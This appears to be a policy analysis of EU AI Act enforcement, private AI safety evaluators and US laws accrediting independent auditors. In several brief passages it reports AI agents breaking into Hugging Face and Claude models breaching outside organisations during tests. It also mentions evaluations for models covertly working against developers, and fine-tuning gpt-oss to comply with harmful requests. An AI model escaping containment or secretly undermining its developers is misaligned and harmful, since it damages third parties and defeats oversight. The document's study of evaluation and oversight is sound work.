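The first formal information requests followed in late August 2026. They came in two sets, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set covered the safety and security of models, independent external evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission did not name its recipients, but Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part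 in informal dialogues.

Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, which was a Saturday, but Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, dates them to Monday 24 August. The earlier date seems more likely because his firm represents AI providers and saw the Office's supervision firsthand. He adds that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

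The documents were titled "Simple request for information". Article 91 requires providers of general-purpose models to supply the information, and Article 101 allows fines if they don't. Elsewhere in the Act's enforcement system, companies may decline to answer a simple request.

On 11 September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that providers should "get their house in order". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), citing the news agency AFP, reports him adding that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model in extreme cases. A month later the Commission was still reviewing companies' replies to the August requests. Arab48 reports that more than 30 companies gave answers about safety and security, whereas Mondaq gives that number for the copyright requests. The requests are not findings of wrongdoing,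 and reports of these first months mention no Article 92 evaluation of an open-weight model.

It is also unclear how many such evaluations the Office could carry out. The Commission says it has built the necessary structures and skills, but its account of the preparations omits the number of technical staff. The panel's 60 experts add scientific advice, but they are not a permanent team that can run and retrain large models. On the public record, AISI has shown more technical depth, though the AI Office has much stronger legal powers.

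The Office does not depend on fees from developers, but it is not politically independent. Virkkunen's responsibilities include both Europe's technological sovereignty and the supervision of AI. The Commission therefore has an interest in the success of European developers such as Mistral, and would have to show that it treated them no more leniently than American or Chinese ones.

### Weights published outside the EU

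The Act applies to providers wherever they are based, so Z.ai, a Chinese company, must comply if its publication of GLM-5.2 counts as commercial supply to the EU market. Arab48 reports that the August requests also went to Chinese companies, so the Commission evidently considers some Chinese developers within its jurisdiction.

*Article 54* requires a provider outside the EU to appoint an EU representative before placing a model on the EU market. Models that qualify as open source are exempt unless they have systemic risk. Classifying GLM-5.2 as having systemic risk would therefore require Z.ai to appoint a representative as well as evaluate the model's systemic risks. A representative gives the Commission someone to contact but does not guarantee that the developer can or will pay a fine.

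The Commission could test the published weights without Z.ai's cooperation and use the results to decide whether to designate the model as a systemic risk. It would still need Z.ai's help to learn how the company trained and tested the model, or to obtain unpublished versions. If Z.ai refused, the Commission could fine it, though the Commission's reach would have the same limits as a British regulator's.

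A withdrawal order would achieve less because it would not affect copies already in circulation. Article 93 allows the Commission to request measures from providers but gives it no general power over platforms that only host someone else's model. National authorities can act against many of the AI systems that European companies build on the weights, but that would not stop private use.

The Commission could achieve more if a developer released a model in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3. Once European customers could use the model through an API, it would be on the market, and the developer could no longer argue that Article 92 did not yet apply. The weights would still be private, and the Commission could issue an interim order to keep them private if there was evidence of an infringement. But the staged release of GLM-5.3 delayed the weights by only two weeks. In that time the Office would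 have had to consult the Board, obtain access and complete enough tests to justify an order.

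## Private evaluators as they work today

The European Commission can appoint outside experts to test a model, and CAISI already relies on private partners for some of its work. Neither has many organisations to choose from. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits, that attracted little attention until the summer of 2026.

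### The main organisations

The table lists seven evaluators that have worked with OpenAI or Anthropic. "Alignment" is the field's term for whether a model does what people intend.

| Evaluator | Main subjects | Developers |
|---|---|---|
| METR | How long a task a model can complete alone; developers' risk reports; incidents | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Apollo Research | Whether a model secretly works against its developer | OpenAI |
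| Irregular | Cyberattacks | OpenAI |
| SecureBio | Biology | OpenAI, Anthropic |
| Transluce | Gaps in a developer's own alignment tests | OpenAI |
| Goodfire | Faults that appear while a model is in training | OpenAI |
| Faculty, part of Accenture | Attacks on models, alignment, safeguards | Anthropic |

These details come mainly from OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Anthropic's announcements. Most of the evaluators' work concerns closed models. The main open-weight model examined before release was gpt-oss, which both METR and SecureBio assessed. Irregular and SaferAI tested GLM-5.2 only after Z.ai had released it.

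Private evaluators are funded in different ways. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in cash or in free use of its models, though some decline. It says payment never depends on the result. METR says it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. Anthropic pays Faculty directly but says pooled or government funding should replace this arrangement in the long term.

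In February 2025, an agreement with the American centre made Scale AI the first outside company authorised to test models on the centre's behalf. FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation* reports that a developer could have its model tested under the agreement and then decide whether to share the results with government institutes. A mandate would need to require sharing, because a developer with a bad result has the most reason to keep it private.

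### Levels of assurance

How much an outside test can establish depends on what the evaluator can see. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly draw conclusions about one system. At the higher levels, they take less on trust and examine the whole organisation, including its security and how it makes decisions. At AAL-4, the highest level, an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

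AAL-1 is the best current practice, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a starting point for all frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require evaluators to use more non-public information and rely less on company statements. They consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet feasible.

One of the first audits classified as AAL-1 is METR's review of a report by Anthropic on the risk that its models might sabotage people's work. Anthropic gave METR redacted and unredacted drafts, and METR obtained more non-public evidence in writing and in conversation. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received for a later review: five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore check Anthropic's argument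 closely, but much of the evidence came from Anthropic.

Brundage and colleagues define frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the state of the art, so GLM-5.2 would have qualified. But an audit of this kind needs the developer's cooperation, even when the weights are public. Without it, the evaluator can't interview staff, read training records or find out what the developer knew about the risks when it published the weights.

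### What outsiders reviewed before the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss in 2025 are the best-documented case of outsiders examining an open-weight model before its release. OpenAI tested whether an attacker with technical skill, good training infrastructure and a large computing budget could bring the model to "High" capability. Its researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests. They then trained one version on biology, using data from human experts and giving it web access, and another on hacking challenges.

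OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review this method. It did not ask them to repeat the training, because that required infrastructure and expertise "not commonly available outside of major AI labs", as OpenAI put it.

The reviewers received an early draft of the research paper, details of the training data, and results from a modified version of o4-mini, one of OpenAI's closed models, rather than from gpt-oss itself. METR also received transcripts of the o4-mini tests. According to the model card, the technical report OpenAI published with gpt-oss, the reviewers had a one-hour question session with the researchers. They saw all this early enough to influence the experiments on gpt-oss.

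OpenAI also limited what they could recommend. Each recommendation had to concern catastrophic risk and either improve the attempt to draw out dangerous capabilities or add evaluations. OpenAI had to be able to carry it out within 14 business days using data it could obtain.

The three reviewers made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers marked as highly urgent. By METR's count, OpenAI fully implemented 8 of METR's 17 recommendations: 5 of 7 on drawing out capabilities, 2 of 6 on additional evaluations, 1 of 3 requests for information and none on mitigation. OpenAI counted 9, probably including a request that METR considered only partially met.

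Some of the recommendations substantially improved the tests. OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures, because the model seemed weakest at spotting such faults. It corrected ProtocolQA, which had overestimated performance, and reran all the models. It also built a new test with three questions on each of 52 procedures that scientists had used in their own laboratories. The procedures were not available online, so a model could not have memorised them.

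OpenAI rejected three urgent recommendations and gave its reasons. One reviewer, for example, wanted the model to get several attempts at every test, with the best one counted. OpenAI declined because it had partly tried this elsewhere and expected little further gain. A reviewer also suggested dropping ProtocolQA from the criteria, but OpenAI kept it because it measured something the other tests did not.

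The reviewers could not check whether OpenAI's conclusion followed from its results. All the models OpenAI tested beat the human average of 40 per cent on a virology test and the 80th-percentile expert's 63 per cent on a test of practical laboratory knowledge. But they all scored below the median expert's 42 per cent on ProtocolQA and the 80th-percentile expert's 36.4 per cent on the new test. Whether these mixed results amount to "High" capability depends on how OpenAI weighs them. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology and chemistry in advance, but did not disclose them or explain its reasoning.

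METR's task also excluded the decision to publish the weights. OpenAI did not ask METR to consider attackers with more resources than OpenAI had assumed. For instance, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for legitimate work and then publish a version that others could misuse.

SecureBio went beyond reviewing methods and tested a modified version of gpt-oss. It used standard biology tests, design tasks and attempts by its own staff to obtain dangerous help. The modified model generally did better than the unmodified DeepSeek R1-0528, then the strongest open-weight model available for comparison, but was less reliable and thorough than OpenAI's closed o3. OpenAI later compared gpt-oss with two newer open-weight models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2. Its finding that gpt-oss added little to existing biological risk therefore rests partly on comparisons that it ran alone. On at least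 one test, OpenAI compared its modified model with unmodified rivals that had no web access, which would tend to exaggerate the danger of gpt-oss.

The review improved OpenAI's experiments but left OpenAI in control of them. If few outsiders can train models at this scale, an accredited evaluator would need either public computing power or a legal right to decide which attacks the developer simulates.

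### Access, deadlines and control over publication

Even the access that METR and SecureBio had to gpt-oss is unusual. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators had only the access an ordinary customer has. Developers sometimes didn't name the evaluators they had used. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave selected evaluators early versions of the model. Those working on biology and cyber risks could test it with and without safeguards, and several others could read the model's reasoning.

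Time is another constraint. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) report in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that developers have set extremely short deadlines. Even investigations of serious incidents can start with too little time. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, first planned to spend two days at OpenAI. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, they spent six days there over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data.

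Developers can also control what evaluators publish. OpenAI has released extracts from its contracts that require evaluators to get written approval before publishing and treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential. METR needed OpenAI's approval for its account of the gpt-oss review, which it published more than two months after the model's release. METR says its conclusions did not change, but that OpenAI had it remove a reference to differences between the draft and published versions of the research paper. The reference was part of METR's discussion of how OpenAI responded to METR's request for clear risk thresholds.

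Such a contract is particularly restrictive for open-weight models, because an evaluator that finds a serious danger cannot warn the public without the developer's permission until the model is released, and by then nobody can recall it. But one of OpenAI's extracts allows disclosures that the law requires, so a statute could oblige evaluators to report dangerous findings to a regulator before release, even if the developer objected.

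Some confidentiality is justified, because a report on how a model helps with a biological weapon could itself be dangerous, and developers have real trade secrets. But a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information companies want to protect can also be relevant to judging a model's risk. When the developer decides what to redact, readers can't easily tell why something was removed.

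### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after a series of incidents involving AI agents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised outsiders much deeper access. On 12 September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. They can follow a model through training and question the people who build it. Amodei said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match the commitment.

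Anthropic announced its first partner, Accenture, six days later. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this type of work over five years. That is far more than AISI or CAISI receives, and it could relieve the shortage of evaluators. But on the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter arguing that embedded evaluators should not have other significant commercial business with the companies they examine. Accenture appears not to meet this standard, because it already had a joint business group with Anthropic, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out.

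On 29 September the leaders of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The one-page accord is voluntary, sets no rules for the reviews and lets the companies choose the evaluator.

Despite the promise of free publication, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control as late as 5 October, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters. The companies feared that evaluators might take trade secrets to competitors, and considered having employees watch the evaluators work. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the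 right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

The terms Anthropic announced on 15 October were more generous than those of the gpt-oss review. Six METR employees now have office space, company computers and about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto their findings. It can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can publicly object without revealing what was redacted.

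METR's terms are the most generous of Anthropic's three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report. Evaluators in the second tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to the same sort of redactions as METR. An evaluator must therefore earn Anthropic's trust before it can publish without approval, and until then it has a reason to avoid offending the company. A law could give every accredited evaluator the same publication rights from the start.

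Anthropic also keeps some information from METR, including customer data and the architecture of its models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, the company worries that evaluators who also work elsewhere could leak the architecture. Withholding the architecture would make little sense for an open-weight release, because evaluators need it to run and modify the weights themselves, and the developer is about to reveal it anyway.

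OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements covering Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that Apollo will look for models that covertly work against their developers' intentions and check whether OpenAI would notice. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. The assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as source code and unfinished models.

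Critics say this is less than Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but agrees the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

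An earlier dispute makes limits on contact with staff matter more. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs are unlikely to tell an evaluator about a problem. A statute that relied on staff interviews would have to protect the employees interviewed.

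### The security of the tests themselves

An evaluator can also cause harm through its own mistakes. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during misconfigured cyber evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Tom's Guide reports that the models were supposed to be in sealed test environments but reached the open internet, and that METR is investigating. In the Muse Spark 1.1 incident, a testing vendor made the mistake.

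The incidents show that an evaluator can be good at testing a model's hacking ability and still fail to contain the model. They don't show that private evaluators are less careful than developers, or that a government laboratory would be safer, since developers make such mistakes too. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation run by OpenAI itself.

An accrediting body would need to inspect an evaluator's test networks as well as its methods. It could require proof that the networks are isolated, and monitoring that stops a test when a model reaches an outside system. For open-weight models, it would also have to check how the evaluator stores unreleased weights, because a thief could publish them before the developer had decided whether the model was safe to release.

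### Shared staff and shared views

Critics also object that evaluators are too close to developers, both personally and in their beliefs. AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, and others question METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR replies that it takes no money from AI companies or their executives, but this does not address the objection, because people can share friends, former employers and assumptions without any payment.

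Kalkar and colleagues make a broader version of the argument. They warn of "industry and ideological capture", in which evaluators come to see their job as the developers see it. They say plans for accredited evaluators focus on catastrophic risks at a few leading companies and neglect the everyday harms of AI in use. Their proposed remedy would bring more work to evaluators outside this small group, including Humane Intelligence, which Chowdhury runs. The criticism is also weaker for open-weight models, because the main reason to test them before release is the risk of large-scale misuse.

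Evaluators' defenders reply that hardly anyone else has the necessary expertise. Brundage and colleagues argue that governments struggle to recruit and keep enough specialists, and that using private auditors under public supervision would also prevent any one institution from holding too much power. Some of them work at METR, Apollo, Transluce and SaferAI, so they are partly arguing for their own field. But government hiring supports their point about expertise, since Collin Burns came to CAISI from the companies it tests. A rule excluding everyone with ties to those companies would also leave government laboratories short of people.

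Evaluators' closeness to developers could distort their findings in either direction. Those who share Anthropic's fears about AI might exaggerate a model's danger, which would suit a company that wants stricter rules for its competitors. Those who hope to work for a developer might understate the danger. METR's public criticism of OpenAI's undisclosed thresholds suggests that closeness does not always make an evaluator lenient.

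There is better evidence that the need for access influences evaluators. METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but told readers that they had written and redacted the report with some concern about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after future incidents, Reuters reports. A legal right of access would largely remove that pressure, because the evaluator would no longer need an invitation.

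Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes similar protocols. These rules would not change anyone's beliefs, but a regulator could decide which risks to test, so that evaluators did not just choose the ones they and the developers worry about most. For open-weight models, later tests by other laboratories could expose an evaluator that regularly exaggerated or understated the danger.

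## American laws and bills that accredit private evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own outside evaluators and negotiate the terms with them. In 2026, several American states passed laws that begin to regulate this work. California will approve private evaluators but does not require developers to use them. Illinois requires large developers to hire an auditor every year, though the state does not approve auditors. Two proposals in Congress would both license evaluators and require developers to use them.

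The table compares the main texts. It draws partly on an overview that Kalkar and colleagues compiled in October 2026.

| Law or bill | Status | Who approves evaluators | Who must undergo evaluation | How often | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, by designation | Nobody | No set interval | Risks of AI in general |
| California AB 1405 | Signed September 2026 | Government Operations Agency, by registration | Nobody | No set interval | Whatever the audited law covers |
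| Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 2026 | Nobody | Large frontier developers | Yearly from 2028 | Catastrophic |
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed May 2026 | Department of Consumer Protection | Nobody | No set interval | Set by the state |
| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, June 2026 | CAISI, by licence | Large frontier developers | Every six months | Catastrophic |
| FRONTIER AI Act | Introduced July 2026 | Commerce Department, by licence | Very large frontier developers | Every six months | Catastrophic |

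### California's designated IVOs

The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write rules for designating independent verification organisations (IVOs). An applicant must describe its qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods it plans to use. The agency must consider whether the applicant can assess the risks of an AI system or model, has enough technical staff, manages conflicts of interest and is free from control by the companies it assesses. An IVO can charge those companies market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

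The agency must also write procedures for suspending or ending a designation on grounds that include false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records and cybersecurity lapses. The cybersecurity ground could allow the agency to act against an IVO whose carelessness let a model escape from a test network, as happened to several developers and a testing vendor in 2026.

The agency has yet to write the criteria that will determine how much technical depth a designation guarantees. The statute covers an applicant's ability to assess a model "in operation", which poorly describes weights that nobody outside the company has used. It does not require applicants to show that they can remove a model's safeguards or retrain it. The agency could add this requirement, because the statute sets only a minimum. The agency must also convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers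 from competing AI companies, and these groups could propose separate criteria for evaluators of open-weight models.

SB 813 does not require anyone to hire an independent verification organization (IVO) or undergo an audit before developing, deploying or operating AI in California. *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a press release from the office of Sen. Jerry McNerney, the Democrat who wrote the bill, calls the law a voluntary framework.

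The law also sets no penalty for a bad finding. Each IVO must report to the agency and the legislature once a year on its methods, governance and funding, but not on the models it has tested. A developer could therefore hire an IVO, learn that its open-weight model was dangerous and publish the weights anyway, and the state might never find out.

### The legal protection that SB 813 lost

SB 813 originally offered developers a strong reason to volunteer for certification. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the 2025 bill would have had the state's Attorney General designate private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" (MROs) for renewable three-year terms. An MRO would certify AI models and applications, and could decertify any that no longer met its requirements.

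If a certified model injured someone or damaged property and the victim sued, the court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The victim could have won only by rebutting that presumption with evidence. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield" and noted an exception for intentional misconduct.

A January 2026 amendment replaced the MROs with IVOs and removed the presumption. The version that became law says only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm, so a developer can still cite its audit in court.

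The legal protection would have suited open-weight models poorly. Most of the danger comes from copies that users have modified, but an MRO would have certified the original. If someone caused harm with a copy stripped of its safeguards, a court would have had to decide whether the certificate for the intact model still protected the developer. Decertification would also have worked poorly, because it could end the developer's future legal protection but could not recall the weights.

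Removing the shield avoided these problems but also removed most of the incentive to use an IVO. The remaining incentive is the hope of reassuring customers, insurers or a court. That may be enough for a company selling AI to hospitals or banks, but it is a weaker reason for a developer that gives its weights away and has no contract with most of the people who use them.

Another amendment, in August 2026, removed a seven-member standards commission that earlier versions would have created and gave its remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. According to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026), the Senate had passed the January version 31 to 7. No senator voted against the final version.

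### California's register of auditors

SB 813's companion law covers a wider group of firms than SB 813 does and vets them less. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. To register, an auditor submits its name, the laws it audits against, any certifications it holds, a description of up to 500 words and an account of its procedures. The law does not require the agency to test an auditor's competence before listing it, and the register must state that California does not endorse anyone on it.

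AB 1405 relies instead on rules of conduct. A registered auditor cannot audit work it designed or carried out. Nobody may take part in a company's audit while negotiating for a job there. Nor may they audit a subject for which they had material responsibility at that company in the previous 12 months. The audit team must collectively have the necessary expertise. Employees and members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register or refer the case to the Attorney General.

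Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's rules instead. If an accountant breaks the law, the agency notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates. The profession's rules are older than any rules for AI evaluators and stricter about independence, but they were not designed to test whether a firm can find dangerous capabilities in a model. They include a general duty of competence, so an accounting firm would probably have to hire specialists.

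A useful provision requires every audit report to describe what the auditor did not assess, including gaps in its access to information and systems. An auditor who never received an open-weight model's weights would have to say so in the report. But the report goes to the company, and the law does not require the company to publish it.

The register may have little to do with dangerous models at first. A covered AI audit assesses the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, and California's law on frontier models does not require an audit. A laboratory could probably keep testing whether models can help with biological weapons without registering, as long as it does not check compliance with any law.

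According to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), the agency estimated that an earlier version of the bill would cost between $5 million and $10 million a year. The higher figure is about what CAISI reportedly spends in total each year. The enacted law lets the agency charge auditors up to the reasonable cost of running the register. If 100 auditors split a cost of $5 million equally, each would pay $50,000 a year, which could deter small non-profit evaluators.

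### Annual audits in Illinois

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. The act requires every "large frontier developer" to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. A large frontier developer is a company that has trained a "frontier model", defined as one whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later, the company must also hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

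Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

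The version of Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed requires an auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. The auditor and the developer cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the result. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for its work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but the developer can insist that it read them on company premises and can restrict note-taking.

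According to the CPA Practice Advisor column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Illinois's law is the first in the United States to require an outside check on an AI company's safety claims, but it does not settle who will do the audit. No public authority approves the auditor in advance. The developer decides who is competent, and the state can object only afterwards, by arguing that the company did not have the audit that the law requires.

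An Illinois auditor could in principle cite a California designation as proof of competence, which would supply the missing approval. But California has until 1 January 2028 to write its criteria, the day Illinois's audits begin, so the first companies to comply will probably have to choose auditors that no state has vetted. California's register could open as much as a year later, and it may not cover audits under Illinois law, because the state asks auditors to list the California laws they audit against.

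An audit that finds problems leads mainly to publicity. The auditor's report must explain each material departure from the Act and recommend improvements where appropriate. Within 30 days of receiving it, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. The Attorney General can sue a company that breaks the Act, such as by skipping the audit or failing to publish a required document. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with annual revenue of $500 million, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of that revenue. Levi and colleagues mention no power to stop a release.

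Illinois's auditor checks whether the company wrote an adequate framework, followed it and gave suitable people responsibility for it. Unlike a laboratory such as Irregular or SecureBio, the auditor doesn't have to run the model. If a company's framework called only for testing refusals and the company did this carefully, the auditor could find it compliant even though nobody had tested the model with its safeguards removed.

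The law encourages outside testing. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) lists the use of third-party evaluators among what a framework must include. The Senate's text is less demanding, because the developer need only describe how it approaches using third parties to assess risk. When it releases a model, the developer must also summarise how much outside evaluators were involved, which could be very little.

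### Connecticut and other states

Connecticut's HB 5222 sets up a more limited form of accreditation. According to Kalkar and colleagues, it lets the Department of Consumer Protection approve up to five expert-led IVOs in a pilot programme to assess AI systems against the state's risk standards. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can obtain "evidentiary support" in civil cases. This benefit resembles what is left of SB 813's shield, but in Connecticut a company must pass the assessment, not just undergo it.

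A small pilot lets the state compare evaluators and drop the scheme if they perform badly. But the pilot assesses systems, meaning products built with AI, whereas an open-weight release is only a model. Connecticut's IVOs could learn a lot about a chatbot that a bank builds on downloaded weights and still have no reason to test what other people could do with the weights.

Virginia has only commissioned a study of whether independent verification organizations (IVOs) would be useful. A bill introduced in Ohio in December 2025 would let the Attorney General license them. Each IVO would choose which risks to assess, and could lose its licence if it lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The rule on obsolete methods is worth copying, because an evaluator may learn little from giving a 2027 model a test that challenged models in 2025.

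### Two federal proposals

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), an analysis prepared for a legislative hearing, gives the fullest account of it. Under the draft, CAISI would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licences. A large frontier developer would have to retain a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to unredacted materials, staff and records. The IVO would verify compliance with the Act and judge whether the company's framework, governance and precautions were adequate.

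The judgement of adequacy is an important addition to the Illinois model, because a company that faithfully followed a weak framework could still receive a bad report. The results would also go to CAISI, which could refer a case to the Attorney General or another federal agency. This would be a new role for CAISI, and it conflicts with H.R. 9363, which would deny the centre regulatory powers.

Kalkar and colleagues add that the draft would protect IVOs from lawsuits, except for wilful misconduct, and would override some state AI laws. Immunity could attract evaluators, since one missed danger might otherwise bankrupt them. But losing a licence would then be the main penalty for carelessness, so CAISI would need enough staff to check the evaluators' work, which would be difficult on its present budget.

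The FRONTIER AI Act, which members of both parties introduced in July, would have the Commerce Department license IVOs. Every six months, the IVOs would assess very large frontier developers to verify that they were mitigating catastrophic risks. CAISI would develop evaluation methods and standards. Because CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, the department would be responsible for both the licences and the methods under either proposal.

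In October 2026, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft and the FRONTIER AI Act as an introduced bill, so neither had created any licences or duties. If Congress passed a licensing law, Illinois's audits might not continue separately. The Illinois Senate's version of SB 315 lets a developer comply by following a federal law that the state has recognised as equivalent, if that law also requires independent audits.

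### Arguments over private verification

Supporters say IVOs let government set goals without employing every specialist itself. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, called SB 813 and AB 1405 "complementary measures". In a passage that the California committee quotes, it describes a market in which the state chooses outcomes such as safety, privacy and security, and qualified experts verify whether AI systems achieve them. It was writing about the June version of SB 813, which would have created state safety standards. The final law kept the experts but dropped those standards, so less of this argument applies to it.

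McNerney argues that California must act because Washington is "unable or unwilling" to. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told CIO Dive that the California laws were a first step towards a system with more required audits. On this view, a state has to identify competent evaluators before it can sensibly require anyone to hire them. OpenAI also called the laws a step in the right direction but said it would prefer Congress to require technical assessments nationally.

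Business groups also think competence should come first. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and other associations opposed an earlier version of AB 1405 because, they argued, the AI auditing field was "virtually non-existent". They wanted auditors to be certified professionals with clear standards, a duty of confidentiality and legal responsibility for misconduct. Their objection is a reasonable argument against Illinois's choice to require audits before anyone has approved the auditors, but a poor one against accreditation, which is one way to create the profession they say is missing.

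The Chamber also opposed the seven-member commission in the June version of SB 813. It argued that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for health care, finance, cybersecurity and every other use of AI, whereas established standards bodies can draw on thousands of specialists. It added that the commission's standards might become binding in practice without the public notice and judicial review that normally apply to regulations. The legislature answered much of these objections by abolishing the commission, but the agency still has to find the expertise.

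Mandatory audits have met strong resistance in California. The committee's analysis lists several bills from which legislators removed an audit requirement before passage. One became the state's frontier AI law of 2025, and an early version of it would have required annual audits of large developers. As of July 2026, California had enacted no law requiring independent audits of AI systems or models.

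Illinois's SB 315 had more support from the largest companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although the Trump administration strongly opposed state regulation of AI developers in general. Both companies already published safety frameworks and hired outside evaluators, so an audit would probably cost them less than it would cost a competitor starting from nothing. The law firm Cooley warns that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in lawsuits. It advises companies to review how legal privilege, the rule that keeps some communications with lawyers confidential, applies. A statute should make clear that companies can't use privilege to withhold test results from the evaluator. Otherwise, they will have a reason to send their most worrying findings through lawyers.

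Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey by Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, in which 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of IVOs. But most respondents could hardly have known how well IVOs work, since states had barely begun to create them.

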